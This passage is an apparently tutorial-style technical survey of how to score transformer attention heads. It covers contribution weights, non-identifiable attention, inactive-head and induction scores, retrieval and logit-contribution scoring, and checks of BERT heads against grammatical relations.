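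### Direction matters too

Two long vectors can cancel each other out. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, account for this by measuring how far each token's term points along the vector that the head actually writes. If $o_i = z_i W_O$ is that vector, the contribution weight of token $j$ is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot a_{ij}\tilde v_j}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = a_{ij}\;\frac{\lVert\tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\;\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

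The contribution weights for a query sum to one, like attention weights, but they can be negative when a token pulls against the result. Here are the three measures for the toy head that read "the cat sat":

| Token | Attention weight | Weight × length | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| cat | 0.67 | 1.90 | 0.83 |
| sat | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also define a version that replaces $o_i$ with the summed output of all heads in the layer, so that the weights add up to one over heads and tokens together. They tested this version on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each layer, they zeroed the value vectors of the tokens that a measure ranked highest and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting text. The better the measure, the more damage this should do. Contribution weights did best, followed by weight times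 length and then attention weights. The ranking was the same when they zeroed the value vectors of the lowest-ranked tokens and looked for the least damage.

They excluded sink tokens from these tests. When they allowed sinks to be removed, ranking by attention weight put the sinks at the top, and the models' performance collapsed immediately. A model can depend on a sink that carries no information about the text, so this result doesn't favour attention weights, even though they identified the tokens whose removal hurt most.

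Direction turned out to matter more than length for most tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weight alone explained 45% of the variance in contribution weights for tokens after the first. Multiplying it by relative length raised this to 58%, and multiplying it by the cosine instead raised it to 83%. For the first token, attention weight explained only 8%. That token received 0.708 of the attention on average but made up 0.142 of the contribution. (The paper lists exactly the same figures for a 3-billion-parameter model, which may be a copying error. For a 1-billion-parameter model it gives 0.632 and 0.243.)

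Contribution weights can also miss tokens whose removal would change the head's output. Suppose two tokens have attention weights of 0.45 and transformed vectors (5, 0) and (−5, 0), and a third has a weight of 0.1 and the vector (0, 5). The first two cancel, so the head outputs (0, 0.5) and the contribution weights are 0, 0 and 1. Yet zeroing the first token's vector would change the output to (−2.25, 0.5). The contribution weights correctly describe the sum, but they don't predict the effect of removing a term. Attention weight times vector length is 2.25 for each of the first two tokens, so that measure would at least have flagged them.

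### Different weights, same output

More generally, cancellation means that different attention weights can produce the same head output. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that this happens on long texts, and calls such weights non-identifiable.

Take one query that can attend to $n$ tokens, write its weights as a row $a$, and stack the transformed vectors $\tilde v_j$ as the rows of a matrix $T$. The head then writes $aT$. Each value vector has only $d_h$ numbers, so the rank of $T$ is at most $d_h$, however long the text. If $n$ is larger than $d_h$, the rows of $T$ are linearly dependent, and some nonzero row $\tilde a$ satisfies $\tilde a T = 0$. Therefore

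$$(a + \tilde a)\,T = aT$$

The rows with this property form the null space of $T$, which has at least $n - d_h$ dimensions. For $a + \tilde a$ to be a valid set of weights, the entries of $\tilde a$ must sum to zero, which removes at most one dimension. The weights must also be nonnegative. Softmax weights are all positive, so scaling $\tilde a$ down enough always satisfies this condition. Therefore, whenever $n \geq d_h + 2$, infinitely many sets of weights give the same output.

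Different attention weights can produce the same head output. For example, a head might attend to four tokens whose transformed value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The first two vectors add up to (1, 2), and so do the last two, so moving equal weight from both tokens in one pair to both tokens in the other doesn't change the output. Weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 give (0.5, 1), and so do weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, although a plot of the weights would make the head appear to attend to different tokens.

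Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of each row of weights that lies in the null space and studying the rest, which they call effective attention. In BERT, this removed the large peak on separators in the middle layers. That result agrees with the norms, but the two methods differ on short texts. BERT's heads have 64 dimensions, so with fewer than 64 tokens the null space normally contains only zero, and effective attention equals ordinary attention even when the weight falls on a vector close to zero. Effective attention can also be negative and need not sum to one. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection that keeps the weights a probability distribution.

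The proof does not require that the head could produce the alternative weights from queries and keys. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that the full matrix of logits is a product of queries and keys, so its rank cannot exceed the length of a key. They trained a small classifier on film reviews, sampled reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, and built 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each. Every set met Brunner and colleagues' conditions, but none could have come from keys of 64 numbers. Because Bhardwaj and colleagues generated the alternatives at random, this suggests that usable alternatives are rare but does not rule them out, and they still consider the weights non-unique in general.

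The recorded attention weights are the ones the head used on that run. But if another pattern of weights could have produced the same output, the recorded pattern alone is weak evidence about why the model gave that answer.

### Twelve scores for inactive heads

The measures so far rank tokens within a head. A score for the whole head has to summarise its weights, value vectors or outputs over a text, and the choice affects which heads stand out. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared these options as ways to find heads that are doing nothing on a given input.

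They started from six scores. Below, $N$ is the number of tokens, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $\mathrm{Ent}(a_i) = -\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij}$ is the entropy of the attention weights for query $i$. The entropy is low when the weights concentrate on a few tokens.

| Score | The head counts as inactive if |
|---|---|
| Average weight of first token | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_{i1} > \tau$ |
| Average entropy of query distributions | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathrm{Ent}(a_i) < \tau$ |
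| First token value vector norm | $\lVert v_1\rVert < \tau$ |
| Average value vector norm | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert v_i\rVert < \tau$ |
| Last token head output norm | $\lVert z_N\rVert < \tau$ |
| Average head output norm | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert z_i\rVert < \tau$ |

The other six divide each score by its average over the $H$ heads in the same layer:

$$S_h^{\text{norm}} = \frac{S_h}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h'=1}^{H} S_{h'}}$$

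With this version of the average head output norm, a threshold of 0.1 picks out heads whose outputs are less than a tenth as long as the layer's average. Dividing by the layer's average helps because typical lengths vary between layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value vector norm of 1.0 can be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the last.

The twelve scores select different sets of heads. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set each threshold to select about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, then calculated the intersection over union for pairs of scores, which is the number of heads both selected divided by the number either selected. The highest value was 0.58, which means that two selections of equal size share about 73% of their heads. First-token weight selected fewer than 19% of the heads selected by any other score except its own normalised version. Two random selections of 10%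 would share about 10% of their heads.

To find out which selections were right, they zeroed the selected heads and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. They tested 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each score, they set thresholds from the distribution of its values on MMLU, aiming to select 0% to 30% of heads in steps of five percentage points. They scored and zeroed heads separately for each input, so the zeroed heads could change from question to question. As a control, they zeroed random heads.

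The table gives the largest percentage of heads that could be zeroed while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original, for five of the models and averaged over all 14.

| Model | First-token weight | Best of the other 11 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56 | 17.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.34 | 8.05 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.46 | 19.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.25 | 7.54 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04 | 9.88 |
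| Average of 14 models | 4.61 | 12.18 |

On average, more than 12% of heads were inactive, and first-token weight missed 7.56 percentage points of that share. The average was higher on two other multiple-choice tests, at 21% on PIQA and 14% on WinoGrande.

The comparison slightly favours the alternatives, because it picks the best of eleven scores for each model using the same test that it uses to compare them. But the normalised average head output norm was the best score for eight of the 14 models, and a separate comparison used it for all three of its models. It allowed 8.60% of heads to be zeroed on average, compared with 2.64% for first-token weight. Measuring the output after the output matrix instead of before it gave a similar 8.29%.

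First-token weight did especially badly on OLMo-2, where some heads use a later token as a sink. It was also unstable across datasets. Selecting 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct required a threshold of 0.077 on MMLU and 0.265 on PIQA, and the selected heads were mostly in late layers on MMLU, while many were in early layers on PIQA. For the normalised output norm, the thresholds were 0.457 and 0.435, and the selected heads were spread similarly over the layers on both datasets. An auditor who sets a first-token threshold on one dataset therefore can't assume that it will work the same way on another.

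Low entropy is an even less reliable sign of inactivity, because a head has low entropy whether it puts all its weight on a sink or on exactly the right word.

### Is first-token weight good enough?

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, reach a more favourable conclusion about first-token weight. They zeroed heads one at a time in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and found that those with a high average weight on the start marker almost never mattered for MMLU. They then permanently removed the heads with the highest average weight. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, Gemma-3-4B's average accuracy on eight tests fell only from 0.648 to 0.641. It fell to 0.594 with the better of two standard pruning methods, which rely on the size of parameters and activations.

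This is compatible with Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' results. A head can be safe to remove because it attends almost entirely to a sink, but many removable heads don't show this pattern. Sok and colleagues did not compare their score with head output norms or test OLMo-2. They also found the score less reliable in early layers, where some high-scoring heads in Llama-3.1-8B mattered.

Their tests of written answers suggest that heads that seem "inactive" on multiple-choice questions may still matter when a model writes out its answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that a model solves step by step, the same ratio lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 0.861 to 0.317, although its multiple-choice average barely changed. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested only single passes through the model, and they expect generation to be harder because one wrongly zeroed head can corrupt all the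 text that follows. Their 12% is therefore an estimate of how many heads a model can do without on a typical multiple-choice question, not a fixed set of heads that could be deleted permanently.

### Matching the quantity to the claim

| Claim | Quantity to record | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The head reads from this token | Attention weight, with sink weight listed separately | A large weight may fall on a very short vector |
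| This token supplies most of what the head writes | Contribution weight, alongside weight × length | Tokens that cancel out have contribution weights near zero |
| The head is idle on this text | Average head output norm, relative to the layer | A short output can still decide the answer |
| The head promotes a particular answer | Projection of its output onto that answer's direction | Later layers may change or cancel the output |
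| The model needs the head | Change in the answer after ablation | Other components may compensate |

The third risk is easy to underestimate. Suppose a model prefers "down" to "up" by 0.1 logits, and the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors has length 1. If we ignore the final normalisation, a head that writes a vector of length 0.2 in the direction from "down" to "up" reverses the answer. A test that allows a loss of one percentage point on MMLU could miss such a head, because that is about 140 questions and gains on some questions can offset losses on others.

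The value vectors of attention sinks are short but can still matter. In five open models, *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the sink's value vector was typically 0.05 to 0.30 times as long as an ordinary one. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank the first token's value vectors to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's predictions got steadily worse. They also found that these vectors point slightly against those of other tokens, and suggest that they cancel the noise from many small attention weights. The experiment does not isolate this explanation, because it removes the whole vector rather than just the opposing part, and changes every head in 29 layers at once.

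Individual sink heads can also differ in their effects. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that in models that handle several kinds of input, such as text and images, removing heads with similarly high sink scores improved performance in some cases and harmed it in others.

A large output norm can also overstate a head's importance. A head that writes the same large vector at every position of every text ranks near the top, even though it passes on no information about the text. Subtracting the head's average output before taking the norm would give it a score of zero. Two heads with large outputs that cancel each other also score highly, but together they contribute nothing.

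Even a large contribution along the right direction does not show that the model depends on a component. *reward-lens* (2026) compared direct contributions with activation patching in reward models, which give each answer a single quality rating. In one model, the last feed-forward layer made the largest direct contribution to the rating, 5.60, but patching the late feed-forward layers had almost no effect. Patching the first feed-forward layer had the largest effect, 30.31, even though its direct contribution was unremarkable. The two measures can differ because an early component can matter mainly through what later components do with its output. This reason also applies to attention heads, but the figures do not, since they come from whole layers and a single pair of answers.

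## Scoring a head for a named behaviour

To score heads for a named behaviour, a researcher needs a hypothesis about what a head with that behaviour does, texts on which the behaviour would be easy to detect, and a formula that measures how closely each head matches the hypothesis. The score won't capture anything the hypothesis leaves out.

### The induction score

An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in the text and the current token is A again, the head attends to B and raises B's logit. In ordinary prose a head might attend to B for another reason, such as B being a common word after A, but in a sequence of random tokens only the earlier AB pair predicts that B comes next.

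Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, who tracked how these heads form during training, define an induction head by two properties on repeated random text. Prefix matching means that the head attends to the token that induction predicts will come next. Copying means that its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. The induction score, also known as the prefix-matching score, measures only the first. For a sequence of $L$ random tokens followed by an exact copy of itself, it is

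$$I = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=L+1}^{2L} a_{i,\,i-L+1}$$

The token at position $i$ also appears at position $i-L$, so position $i-L+1$ holds the token that followed it the first time. A head that always puts all its attention on that position scores 1. For a 128-token sequence repeated once, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.005.

*What Survives the Reset* (2026) uses 16 such sequences of 128 tokens and counts a head as an induction head if it scores above 0.3. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that about 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B scored at least 0.3, and some scored as high as 0.98.

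Writing out the indices helps because the same name covers several different measurements. Take the sequence "p q r p q r" and a head at the second "q". The formula above records its weight on the first "r". *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) defines the prefix-matching score as the weight on the first "q". Olsson and colleagues corrected their definition after publication, and it now refers to earlier tokens "followed by" the current one. Read literally, that is the first "p", but their next sentence makes clear that they mean "r". A head that only looks for earlier copies of the current token would score near 1 on the 2024 paper's definition and near 0 on the other two. *HeadMem* (2026) avoids the confusion by reporting an induction score and a duplicate-token score separately.

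The number of copies also affects the score. Olsson and colleagues use four copies of 25 tokens, so a token in the last copy has three earlier matches. Each of the 25 tokens then has 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 weights, which add up to at most 3 because they come from only three queries. Averaging the individual weights therefore caps the score at 0.5, while adding up each query's weights before averaging allows a score of 1. The 0.98 in Llama-3-8B came from a sequence repeated four times, so it cannot be an average of individual weights. A cut-off of 0.3 is much stricter when individual weights are averaged than when each query's weights are added up first.

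The induction score does not measure what the head writes. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that score well on prefix matching but negatively on copying. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of the small model GPT-2, also found heads that make the token that comes next in a repeated random sequence less likely. Someone using only the induction score would label such heads as induction heads, though their effect is the opposite.

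Olsson and colleagues therefore add a copying score. They compute how much the head adds to each token's logit, subtract the mean and set negative values to zero. They then divide the amount for the attended token by the total for all tokens in the sample, and rescale the ratio to run from −1 to 1. They left out the start marker in this test by mistake, and they note that without it, some heads that do prefix matching on real text score unusually low on the test sequences. Removing a model's usual attention sink can thus change the behaviour under test.

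A high score also does not show how much induction a head does on ordinary text. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) estimates that this one-token form of induction accounts for under 2% of attention on prose. The score misses heads that perform looser forms of induction, such as those in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) that attend to the last token of a multi-token concept instead of the next token.

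### The retrieval score

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy information out of long texts. They used needle-in-a-haystack tests, which insert a short passage (the needle) into a long unrelated text and ask a question that the needle answers. Under their hypothesis, a retrieval head copies the needle into the answer token by token. The head gets credit for a token if two conditions hold when the model generates it:

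1. The position with the head's largest attention weight lies in the needle.
2. The token at that position is the token the model generates.

If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set of tokens for which head $h$ gets credit, the retrieval score is

$$R_h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that gets credit for nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and needles at ten different depths, and set the cut-off at 0.1. Only 3% to 6% of heads exceeded it, while 45% to 73% scored zero. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads brought every model's score on the needle test below 50, while masking random heads reduced it far less.

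A head can average 0.1 by copying a tenth of every needle or by copying one needle in ten completely. Wu and colleagues also recorded how often each head copied at least one token. Twelve heads in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B did so in every test, as did 36 in a version of Yi-6B.

Using only the largest weight discards a lot of information. A head that puts 0.45 on the start marker and 0.40 on the right token gets no credit, even if 0.40 is enough for the head to write the token strongly. This could easily happen, since the first token often gets the largest weight. A head that puts 0.02 on the right token and 0.01 on each of 98 others gets full credit.

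The second condition compares the attended token with the model's output, not the head's own output. If one head attends to the right token but writes nothing useful while another head does the copying, both heads get credit.

The score also depends on the answer appearing word for word in the text. Zhang and colleagues note that it can miss heads that help the model paraphrase or reason about a passage. Gema and colleagues measured this effect on NoLiMa, a benchmark where the model must infer the answer from the needle's meaning. The top head's average retrieval score was 0.97 on literal tests and 0.03 on NoLiMa. They attribute the drop to the matching rule, because the token a head reads on NoLiMa is rarely the token the model generates.

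### Logit-Contribution Scoring

In July 2026 Gema and colleagues proposed Logit-Contribution Scoring, a three-step method that replaces the token match with a measure of how much the head's output contributes to the answer.

**Contribution of each position.** Let $t$ be a step at which the model generates a correct answer token $y$, and let $u_y$ be the unembedding vector of that token. The head's contribution from position $j$ is its attention weight times the projection of the transformed value vector onto the answer's direction:

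$$\phi_{tj} = a_{tj}\,(\tilde v_j \cdot u_y)$$

**Contrast.** The needle occupies a span $G$ of $n$ tokens in a text of $N$. The method adds up the contributions from the span and subtracts those from the rest of the text, scaled down to a stretch of the same length:

$$D_t = \sum_{j \in G} \phi_{tj} \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j \notin G} \phi_{tj}$$

If a head contributes the same amount $\phi$ from every position, both terms equal $n\phi$ and the difference is zero. The contrast therefore removes heads that raise the answer's logit whichever position they attend to, for instance because the answer is a common word.

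The head score is the mean of $D_t$ over all answer steps in the trials where the model's output contains more than half of the reference answer's words.

Gema and colleagues illustrate the method with made-up numbers of a typical size, again for the answer "Yuki". The text has 3,000 tokens and the needle has 12. One head in Qwen3-8B puts a weight of only 0.08 on "Kiasma", a token in the needle, but adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki" through that token. The whole needle contributes 4.7. The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3, or 58.3 × 12/2,988 = 0.23 per 12 tokens. The contrast at this step is 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47.

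In this example the needle supplies only 4.7 of the head's total of 63.0, or about 7%. The head still scores highly because its contribution per token is 20 times larger inside the needle than outside. A high score therefore means that the head's push towards the answer is stronger per token inside the needle, but most of the total push can still come from outside it.

The older scores are special cases of this one under strong assumptions. If $\tilde v_j \cdot u_y$ is the same at every position, the score reduces to a contrast of attention weights. A copying head writes whichever token it reads, so it pushes towards the answer only from positions that hold the answer and does not meet this condition, although Gema and colleagues describe it as doing so. Their derivation of Wu and colleagues' retrieval score does treat the head as writing the token it reads. It also assumes that the head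 puts most of its weight on one token and that the unembedding vectors of different tokens are nearly orthogonal. Under these assumptions, a head gets credit under the retrieval score exactly when its logit contrast is positive.

### Does measuring the write help?

To compare the rankings, Gema and colleagues disabled the top heads from each in six models: Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma-3 with 12 and 27 billion, and OLMo-3.1 with 32 billion. On 800 NoLiMa trials that they had not used for scoring, they measured answer quality with ROUGE-L, the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. With 50 heads disabled, ROUGE-L fell to nearly zero in five models and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B.

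These are the results for Qwen3-8B, which scores 0.401 with all its heads working:

| Ranking | ROUGE-L after disabling the top 50 heads |
|---|---|
| Retrieval score, measured on literal tests | 0.292 |
| Retrieval score, measured on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Attention weights with the span contrast | 0.148 |
| Logit-Contribution Scoring | 0.000 |

Random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402, whatever the number disabled.

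The third row is a control that replaces $\phi_{tj}$ with the plain attention weight and keeps everything else the same. It separates the effects of the new method's two changes. With NoLiMa as the scoring data, switching from token matching to a span contrast lowers the result from 0.337 to 0.148, and adding the write term lowers it to zero. So in this model more than half of the improvement comes from the span contrast, though the write term's effect might look larger if the measure could fall below zero.

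The write term also helped in Qwen3-32B, where the control left ROUGE-L at 0.346, and in Gemma-3-12B. It made little difference in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. The control did better in Gemma-3-27B, where disabling its top 20 heads lowered ROUGE-L to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for Logit-Contribution Scoring. The control was still ahead at 50 heads. Measuring the write therefore makes the ranking more reliable across models, but not the best in every model.

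The selected heads are fairly specific to retrieval. Disabling them left factual recall and simple arithmetic near their usual levels. In Qwen3-8B, it lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, where questions combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, where the model has to track objects through a story. Across the six models and two tests, disabling the heads chosen by this ranking lowered accuracy the most in six of the twelve cases. On MuSiQue, disabling the heads chosen by the retrieval score lowered accuracy more in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B.

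Testing the selected heads by disabling them risks circularity. The method selects heads that raise the answer's logit, so disabling them should lower that logit even if they retrieve nothing. To address this, Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they argue also contribute strongly to the answer, but mainly from outside the needle. Disabling these heads left ROUGE-L close to its usual level, as did disabling random heads.

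The control weakens the objection, but two features of the test favour this outcome. First, a head also gets a negative score if it pushes against the answer when it reads the needle, and disabling such a head should help the model. Second, the intervention replaces the head's query with an average one, which makes its attention roughly uniform, but it leaves the values and the output matrix unchanged, so the head still produces output. A head that draws on the whole text could keep contributing much as before.

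**The direct path.** The projection onto $u_y$ assumes that later layers leave a head's output unchanged. If a head's output points towards the answer only after a later layer transforms it, the head will score close to zero.

Gema and colleagues checked the direct-path assumption with a tuned lens, a learned linear map for each layer that converts the residual stream to the form it takes at the last layer. In Gemma-3-27B, the high-scoring heads were still in layers 35 to 60, apart from two new ones in layer 11. The tuned lens removed most of the gap with the attention-only control when they disabled many heads, but it made the ranking of the very top heads worse. The assumption therefore does not fully explain the reversal in that model, and a linear map cannot correct for what feed-forward layers do.

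They also compared the ranking with activation patching, which includes the effects of later layers. For each head, they copied its activation from a run with the needle into a run with the needle removed or scrambled, and measured how far the answer recovered. In Gemma-3-12B, the two methods' top ten lists had three heads in common, close to the two already mentioned for Qwen3-8B. Two random sets of ten would usually share none, so the methods agree more than chance, but not enough to use one in place of the other.

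Some of the disagreement in Gemma-3-12B came from heads in the first layer, which scored highly on logit contribution but not on patching. Later layers may cancel what these heads write. Or the heads may act jointly with others, so that restoring one alone has little effect. Gema and colleagues could not tell which explanation is right.

### An influence score for a classifier

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a classifier with 12 layers that detects prompt injection, meaning text written to hijack a language model's instructions. Their influence score for head $h$ in layer $k$ multiplies three quantities:

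$$S_{k,h} = \Delta_{k,h}\; C_{k,h}\; \alpha_k$$

Here $\Delta_{k,h}$ is the projection of the head's output onto the difference between the "injection" and "benign" directions, so its sign shows which class the head pushes the decision towards. $C_{k,h}$ is the head's share of its layer's attention output, and $\alpha_k$ is the layer's share of the contributions from all attention layers. The rationale is that a head is influential only if it points in a relevant direction and makes up a substantial part of the residual stream. But $\Delta_{k,h}$ already grows with the length of the head's output, so multiplying it by the head's share counts size twice, and the scores no longer add up to the heads' direct contribution to the decision.

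They tested the score by removing the six top-ranked heads and measuring performance on 30,000 prompts, about a third of them attacks. F1, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number, fell by only 0.007 to 0.015 under every ranking they tried. When heads were chosen using correctly detected attacks, removing those ranked highest by the influence score lowered F1 the most, by 0.014, compared with 0.009 for $\Delta$ alone. When heads were chosen using correctly accepted benign prompts, ranking by $\Delta$ alone led to a larger drop than ranking by the influence score, 0.015 compared with 0.009.

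The second group of heads does not match its label well. Removing the six heads that supposedly drive "benign" decisions made the classifier detect 138 fewer attacks but correctly accept only nine fewer prompts, out of about 20,000. Bouger and colleagues suggest that redundancy in the network explains why the effects are small, but it does not explain why removing "benign" heads mainly reduced attack detection. Without a comparison that removes six random heads, it is hard to say how much these effects depend on the ranking.

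### Attention mass and selectivity

Sometimes the behaviour of interest is to attend to whichever part of the input a question concerns. Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, compared two ways of scoring this in models that listen to audio. Each recording contained six people speaking in turn, and the model had to describe what one of them was talking about. Das asked about each speaker and recorded how much attention each head paid to each segment from the last token of the prompt. For each head this gives a table $M$ with six rows and six columns, where $M_{qs}$ is the weight on segment $s$ when the question concerns segment $q$. The two scores are

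$$\text{mass} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{q} M_{qq} \qquad\qquad \text{selectivity} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{q}\frac{M_{qq}}{\sum_s M_{qs}}$$

Mass is the head's average attention weight on the segment in question. Selectivity is that weight divided by the head's total attention to all six segments. The mass score comes from *Gaze Heads* (Gandikota and Bau, 2026), which used it on models that describe comic strips.

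To test the rankings, Das took the top 100 heads from each, added a constant to their attention logits on one speaker's segment and subtracted it on the other five. If these heads control which speaker the model describes, the description should switch to the chosen speaker. A random guess would be right 16.7% of the time.

| Model | Heads in both top 100s | Right speaker, mass ranking | Right speaker, selectivity ranking |
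|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 69 | 64.7% | 98.3% |
| SALMONN | 37 | 80.7% | 90.7% |
| Ultravox | 4 | 1.7% | 99.0% |

Ultravox has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 100 would share about ten, and the two rankings share fewer. With the mass-ranked heads, the description matched no speaker at all on 69.7% of trials, compared with 40.0% when Das did not intervene on the model and 1.0% with the selectivity ranking.

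The Ultravox result does not establish that the mass score caused the failure. The mass score's top heads sit around layer 6 on average and the selectivity ranking's around layer 23, so the damage to the output may come from editing early layers. Das did not test random heads at the earlier depth. Random heads at the later depth gave from 0.7% to 66.3% depending on the draw, so a single random set would not have settled the question. In three further tests, on models that read images, selectivity did better in one and the two rankings were about equal in the others.

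The lack of information about what the heads write explains only part of the gap. When Das multiplied each attention weight by the length of the transformed value vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues had proposed, accuracy with the mass ranking in Ultravox rose from 1.7% to 20.3%. But the share of descriptions that matched no speaker barely changed, at 63.3%.

Steering also shows only what these heads can make a model do. In Ultravox, at a steering strength where the effect had levelled off, 83% of the attention the target segment gained came from the prompt's text and the attention sink, and only 17% from the other speakers. A head that shifts its attention between speakers would take it mainly from the other speakers' segments.

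Mass measures attention to the target without comparing it with attention to anything else, so a head that attends heavily to all audio scores well. Selectivity compares the target with the other segments but doesn't account for how much attention the audio gets overall, so a head that barely attends to the audio can also score well. Gandikota and Bau chose mass partly to avoid heads that appear selective by chance. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) instead subtracts the head's attention to the same evidence when the question is uninformative.

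Three invented heads illustrate how much this choice matters. For the last column, we assume that each head spreads its audio attention evenly over the six segments when the question is uninformative.

| Head | Weight on the target | Weight on each other segment | Mass | Selectivity | Target minus uninformative question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Q | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
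| R | 0.0005 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 | 0.83 | 0.0004 |

Mass ranks P first, although P's attention does not depend on the question. Selectivity does not separate Q from R, although R hardly attends to the audio. The subtraction ranks Q well ahead of both. But the subtraction would fail if P attended to the recording only when the question concerned it. P's weights would then be near zero on the uninformative question, and P would rank first again despite attending to all six speakers alike. To find heads that distinguish between speakers, an auditor needs a comparison in which only the speaker changes.

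Even a well-chosen contrast finds only the heads that do what it measures. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) used interventions to identify the heads behind several steps of an image-reading task, then looked them up in the published mass ranking. The top 100 contained 23 of the 32 heads that read the next item, but only three of the 18 heads that matter for a different part of the task, which is about the number expected by chance. Recomputing the score on the new task raised that count from three to six.

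## Checking head scores against known structure in language and proteins

An auditor can test whether a head attends to a particular relationship, such as that between a verb and its object, by checking how well the head's attention weights pick out token pairs labelled as having that relationship. The labels come from linguists or, for proteins, from laboratory measurements, so the test doesn't rely on anyone's impression of an attention map.

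### Four measures and their baselines

| Measure | Definition | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Most-attended accuracy | Share of tokens whose largest attention weight falls on the true partner | Always choosing the token at the best fixed offset, such as the next one |
| Share of high attention | Share of true pairs among all pairs with a weight above a threshold | How often pairs at the same distance are true pairs |
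| Top-L precision | Share of true pairs among the L pairs with the largest weights, where L is the length of the sequence | Ranking pairs by distance alone |
| AUC (area under the curve) | Probability that a random true pair has a larger weight than a random unrelated pair | 0.5 for guessing, usually more for ranking by distance |

AUC and top-L precision can rank two heads in opposite orders. Suppose a sequence of 150 tokens has 10,440 candidate pairs, 300 of them true. One head gives 1,500 unrelated pairs larger weights than any true pair, and gives all the other unrelated pairs smaller weights than any true pair. Its AUC is 1 − 1,500/10,140, or about 0.85, but its top-L precision is zero. Another head puts 100 true pairs at the top and ranks everything else at random. Its top-L precision and AUC are both about 0.67.

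Related tokens tend to be close together. In English an adjective usually comes just before its noun, so a head that always attends to the next word finds the right noun for most adjectives. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) describes a search for heads that link verbs to subjects or nouns to pronouns. The candidates had the diagonal attention maps typical of heads that attend to the previous or next token, so the researchers could not tell whether these heads tracked grammatical relations or just position.

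If a head beats a good baseline, its attention weights carry information about the relation, at least on texts like those in the reference annotations. This doesn't establish what the head outputs or whether the model depends on it. A head's failure to beat the baseline is ambiguous, because several heads may share the information, or the annotations may divide up the relation differently than the model does.

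### Grammatical relations in BERT

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues tested BERT's 144 heads on newspaper sentences with labelled grammatical relations. In each relation one word depends on another, as "sandwich" depends on "ate" in "ate a sandwich". They took the word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction, leaving out BERT's special markers. For each relation, they compared the best head with the best fixed offset, a rule that always picks the word a set distance away. For direct objects, the best offset is two words to the left, which leads from "sandwich" to "ate" in "ate a sandwich" but not in "ate a cheese sandwich".

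The last column of this table gives the reduction in errors, calculated from their accuracies. This is the head's gain in accuracy over the baseline divided by the baseline's error rate.

| Relation | Best head (%) | Best fixed offset (%) | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb particle ("gave *up*") | 99.1 | 91.4 | 90% |
| Determiner ("*the* cat") | 94.3 | 51.7 | 88% |
| Direct object ("ate a *sandwich*") | 86.8 | 40.0 | 78% |
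| Passive auxiliary ("*was* eaten") | 82.5 | 40.5 | 71% |
| Subject ("*she* ate") | 58.5 | 45.5 | 24% |
| Noun compound ("*stock* market") | 70.4 | 70.2 | 1% |
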